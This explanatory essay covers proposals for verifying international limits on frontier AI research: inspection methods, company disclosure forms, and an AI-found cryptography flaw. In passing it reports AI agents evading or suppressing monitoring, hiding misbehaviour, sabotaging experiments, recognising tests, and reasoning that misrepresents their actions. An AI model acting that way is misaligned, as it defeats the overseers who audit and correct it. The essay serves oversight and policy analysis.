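*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual one. The MIRI draft gives both countries the same training limits and veto, but both would keep the chips they have. Far more of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so American companies could run many more copies of existing models. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a larger share of new chips in return.

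MIRI envisions governments adopting the draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of major training runs. They would agree on binding limits only after testing inspection methods together. The US–China incident channel corresponds to a small part of the second stage, and neither government has promised to give notice of a training run.

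## Making companies disclose their research directions

Inspectors enforcing a limit on chips need to know where the chips are and what they are running. To enforce a limit on research, they would also need to know what a company is trying to discover, which no frontier AI law in force requires companies to disclose. Reports under Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered planned training runs, and under nuclear safeguards, governments rather than companies declare research.

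*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on certain AI research. Scher is the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, which the paper uses as its framework.

### Why the draft treaty restricts research

A limit on chips alone would weaken as algorithms and training data improved. If these improvements made training three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years produce a model that takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. A developer could therefore come close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk without breaking the limit.

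The draft would ban research that advances general-purpose AI and monitor related work. It would also ban research that undermines inspection, such as work on training one model across many small, scattered clusters. Scher leaves open exactly which subjects the draft should cover.

Inspectors would find research much harder to spot than training. Scher cites a study of the techniques behind two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computing in under four days, and the draft treaty would not require groups of up to 16 to be registered.

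However, ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable techniques help only at scale. A secret team would eventually need a big cluster to learn which of its ideas worked, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that.

### Looking for hidden projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective means of uncovering undeclared projects. A whistleblower can reveal what a project is for, which a satellite photograph cannot. Rewards help. The American financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But nobody will come forward if everyone on the project believes in it or is too afraid of the government running it.

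Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit insiders, and trace payments for rented chips or a burst of hiring. These methods work best when the services already know whom to watch. AI research leaves almost no physical evidence apart from the chips, so an unknown group is hard to detect.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present. Interviews might expose conflicts between two colleagues' accounts, but a well-prepared liar could deceive the inspectors. Polygraphs would not help much, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

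Inspectors with an international search warrant could examine files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could reveal a lot if inspectors have the right address and nobody warns the owner. Undercover agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of unregistered computing time. These stings would catch willing freelancers, but not a state programme with its own staff and hardware.

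National leaders could also tell scientists and officials to report forbidden work even if a superior ordered it. This might encourage a nervous engineer to speak up, though the instruction alone would not reveal violations.

### Checking declared laboratories

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot hide that they employ AI researchers. They would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Scher's main methods for doing this miss different things.

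| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips' power and memory use | Jobs that look like forbidden experiments | Disguised jobs and unregistered chips |
| Reviewing code before training | New methods brought into a registered data centre | Methods used only on secret chips |
| Reviewing training data | Banned kinds of data, such as text written by AI | Data left off the declaration |
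| Scanning what models read and write | A model designing forbidden experiments | Disguised requests and unregistered chips |
| AI review of a company's code, logs and documents | A new training algorithm | Work kept off the company's systems |
| Resident auditors | Daily work that differs from the declaration | Work done elsewhere |
| Monitoring software, perhaps in secured offices | Suspicious files, programs and contacts | Ideas that people carry home in their heads |
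| Statements signed by several employees | A project that one of them refuses to cover up | A disciplined conspiracy |
| Registering research plans in advance | Accidental violations | False plans and unexpected results |
| Review before publication | Dangerous results before they spread | Results that nobody submits |
| Company records on request | Contradictions between notes, code and computing jobs | Anything nobody wrote down |
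| Testing models | An unexplained jump in ability | Hidden models, and models that recognise a test |
| Watching chip design software and factories | Forbidden new chips | Research on algorithms |

Reviewing code before training looks especially useful. A secret team might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but the largest clusters would be registered, and a reviewer should notice the unfamiliar algorithm if the team tried to run it on one.

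Companies would probably rather have their code read by software than by foreign engineers. In Scher's design, an AI reviewer could report only that a piece of code seems to contain a new training algorithm, and a person would look at the code only after such a report. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the company had shown the reviewer all of its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

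Some of the less technical methods have good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American listed companies must personally certify their financial reports, and can go to prison for lying.

Scher's remaining measures aim to prevent violations. They include teaching researchers the rules, letting chips run only approved models, keeping algorithms and data secret, and stopping companies from building or spreading models that can do AI research. Restricting chips to approved models resembles copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record.

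The law itself would deter many people. Scher guesses that a ban with serious penalties would cut the effort spent on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The people who carried on would tend to be the most determined.

### Fewer witnesses and more records

Whistleblowers and interviews work because frontier research takes a lot of people. If each member of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 500 members does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. For a project with ten members and thousands of AI agents, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. The small team's real chance is probably lower, because its leaders could choose ten people they trusted.

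A secret AI project currently needs both chips and rare human experts. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier development, few enough for governments to keep track of. Once models can do the research, a project needs only chips and a copy of such a model.

But AI agents leave more evidence of their work than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents produce detailed logs and written reasoning, which auditors can examine. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which human employees would not accept. An inspector at a declared company could search a year of the agents' logs for banned subjects.

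But the company holds the logs and could edit them before the inspector arrives. A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent what the model did. The records may be incomplete even if nobody at the company is cheating, as when OpenAI's internal agents suppressed monitoring alerts.

Automation therefore makes it easier to inspect declared companies but harder to find secret projects. To prevent the problem, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would have worked better a few years ago, because companies already use capable models in their research and a new rule would not remove existing copies of them.

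### Reports on how far automation has gone

Other researchers have proposed narrower duties that would not need a treaty. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies might soon have strong reasons to keep more of their AI systems internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that outsiders can observe a released model but not an internal one. California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use fill part of this gap.

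Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and rate how practical and how sensitive each would be. They are most interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human supervision the research needs and how much it gets. A company could track, for example, which actions its agents may take without approval, how often AI-written work contains mistakes, and how often agents try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour.

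One of the easiest measures is the share of research spending that goes to computing. A rise might mean that AI is replacing staff, but it might also mean that chips have become more expensive, so the measures are more useful in combination.

The measures can also give a warning too late. A company might automate nearly all its research but progress no faster, because people still have to choose which ideas to pursue. If it then automated that step, progress could speed up sharply while the measures barely changed.

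Charnock and colleagues, who propose the 90-day reports on internal models, suggest that a company give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors for, and how it would respond;
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards the internal models have;
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

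Companies already publish some figures of this kind. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported on staff productivity. Anthropic has also reported on its ability to oversee agents and intervene in their work, and OpenAI on how often its agents needed people to intervene. Neither has proposed a threshold for these figures at which it would limit automation. Without one, a regulator could receive accurate figures for years and not know which should cause alarm.

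In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator could require the same kind of statement, so that readers would know whether the redacted material was important.

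### A quarterly declaration

These proposals mostly measure how a company does research, not what it hopes to find. A one-page declaration could cover both. Suppose a fictional company, Alder Labs, has 100,000 H100s and must file one every quarter.

| Subject | Declaration for July to September |
|---|---|
| Use of computing | Training 30%, experiments 20%, internal use of models 15%, customers 35% |
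| Spending | Computing made up 75% of research spending, up from 70% |
| New internal models | On 14 August we began using a model that is much better than our public ones at finding software flaws |
| Human review | An expert reviewed 62% of changes to our main training code |
| Agents' permissions | Agents may start experiments of up to 10²⁰ FLOP without approval |
| Incidents | Agents tried to evade monitoring seven times |
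| Planned training | We will start one run above 10²⁶ FLOP within six months |
| Research aims | We are working on cheaper training, and on models that keep learning after release |
| Sensitive research | We did no work on training a model across scattered small clusters |

The chief executive and five employees from different departments sign the page. Some of these lines would work much better than others.

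| Subject | Is it clear? | Can an inspector check it? | Value to a competitor or hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computing | Only with standard categories | Yes, from job records and electricity use | High, because it reveals strategy |
| Spending | Yes | Yes, from the accounts | Moderate |
| New internal models | No, "much better" needs a named test and a score | Yes, by repeating the test | High, because it tells thieves what to steal |
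| Human review | No, a review could be a quick glance | Partly, by sampling the records | Low |
| Agents' permissions | Yes | Partly, because staff may allow exceptions | Moderate, because attackers learn where nobody is looking |
| Incidents | No, an agent may have misunderstood its instructions | Only for attempts the company noticed | Low for the number, high for the details |
| Planned training | Yes | Yes, from chip reservations and later records | High, because rivals could speed up |
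| Research aims | No, most frontier companies could write the same | Hardly | Low as written, very high with detail |
| Sensitive research | Only with a careful definition | Not from records alone | Low |

A company can make the line on research aims safe to publish only by making it nearly useless. The regulator could instead ask for a list of every project that used more than 1% of the company's computing for experiments, giving each project's purpose in one sentence and the amount of computing it used. Inspectors could compare that list with the company's records of computing jobs.

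For Alder Labs, 1% of experimental computing is about 200 H100s, so this rule would reveal its large programmes but miss an eight-chip experiment. The regulator would need to add a short list of subjects on which the company must report every project, whatever its size.

Alder could publish the figure for human review immediately and give the rest only to its own regulator. A treaty partner would mainly need the statement on sensitive research and the details of the planned training run, and would want to check both.

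### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Companies should report some discoveries before their next quarterly form is due. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government first, and the public learned of them in stages.

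| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses, before the public heard of them |
| Some technology companies | Something in a confidential briefing |
| The public, on 2 December | AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| The public, on 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI had found them, and the newer "post-quantum" standards did not share them |

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

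The 2 December announcement came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and breaks foreign codes. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's advice to move those networks to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details.

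Gradual disclosure suited this case because people could protect themselves without knowing what the flaw was. The newer standards use different mathematics, so a bank can switch to them without learning how to attack the old ones. If the discovery had been a recipe for a new pathogen with no vaccine, a similar announcement would have caused alarm and offered little protection.

The danger to existing systems also affected how much the companies disclosed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two other attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher.

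But the December disclosure had drawbacks. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so people who kept sending secrets during the months of silence may have exposed them. Attackers also learn, even from a vague announcement, that there is a weakness worth looking for.

Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic and OpenAI's claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies have not published the dates. Reporting seems to have been voluntary, since finding a flaw in mathematics is not one of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53. A law could require companies to notify a named agency within a few days, and let an independent panel decide how long to wait before telling the public.

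Disclosure to another country would be much harder. The United States would be very unlikely to give China a method of attacking encryption, even if a research treaty required it. It could perhaps agree to announce that such a method existed and to say which systems people should replace.

### Objections to disclosing research

Companies' most obvious objection is that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Filing reports confidentially with the regulator answers much of this objection, but officials could take what they learn to new jobs, and spies could steal the files. If the reports are also published, delaying publication would help, because last year's computing plans are worth much less to a competitor than this year's. The regulator would still need the original report immediately, so the delay would not protect its copy.

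Publishing only industry totals is of limited use because there are so few frontier companies. If a total covered two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five companies, an average could hide one that does much worse than the rest. If four left 5% of their training changes unreviewed and the fifth left 80%, the average would be only 20%.

Reports could also spread dangerous methods. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work on encryption. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking companies to report only that a finding exists and how severe it is, and by sending inspectors to read the method on the company's premises.

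Companies may also do less research if they fear what the government will do with their reports. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause their work on encryption after they came forward, and it is unclear whether they all complied. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though one that seems sensible. A company that expects a report to lead to a pause has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down.

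The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is a good one for defensive research. It is weaker for work that needs a frontier developer's computing power, which few others have. A government could reassure companies by publishing the conditions for a pause and promising not to punish them for what they report promptly.

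The draft treaty would deliberately discourage some research, at the risk of stopping lawful work too. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for surveillance or political repression. Automated checks that alert a person only when they detect a likely violation would limit this misuse, but only if someone independent controls what the software looks for.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can draw a clear boundary around dangerous research. A list of banned subjects, with quick rulings on doubtful cases, would help honest researchers, but regulators would often learn what belonged on the list only after the research was done. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation, and a reviewer that year would have had little reason to object.
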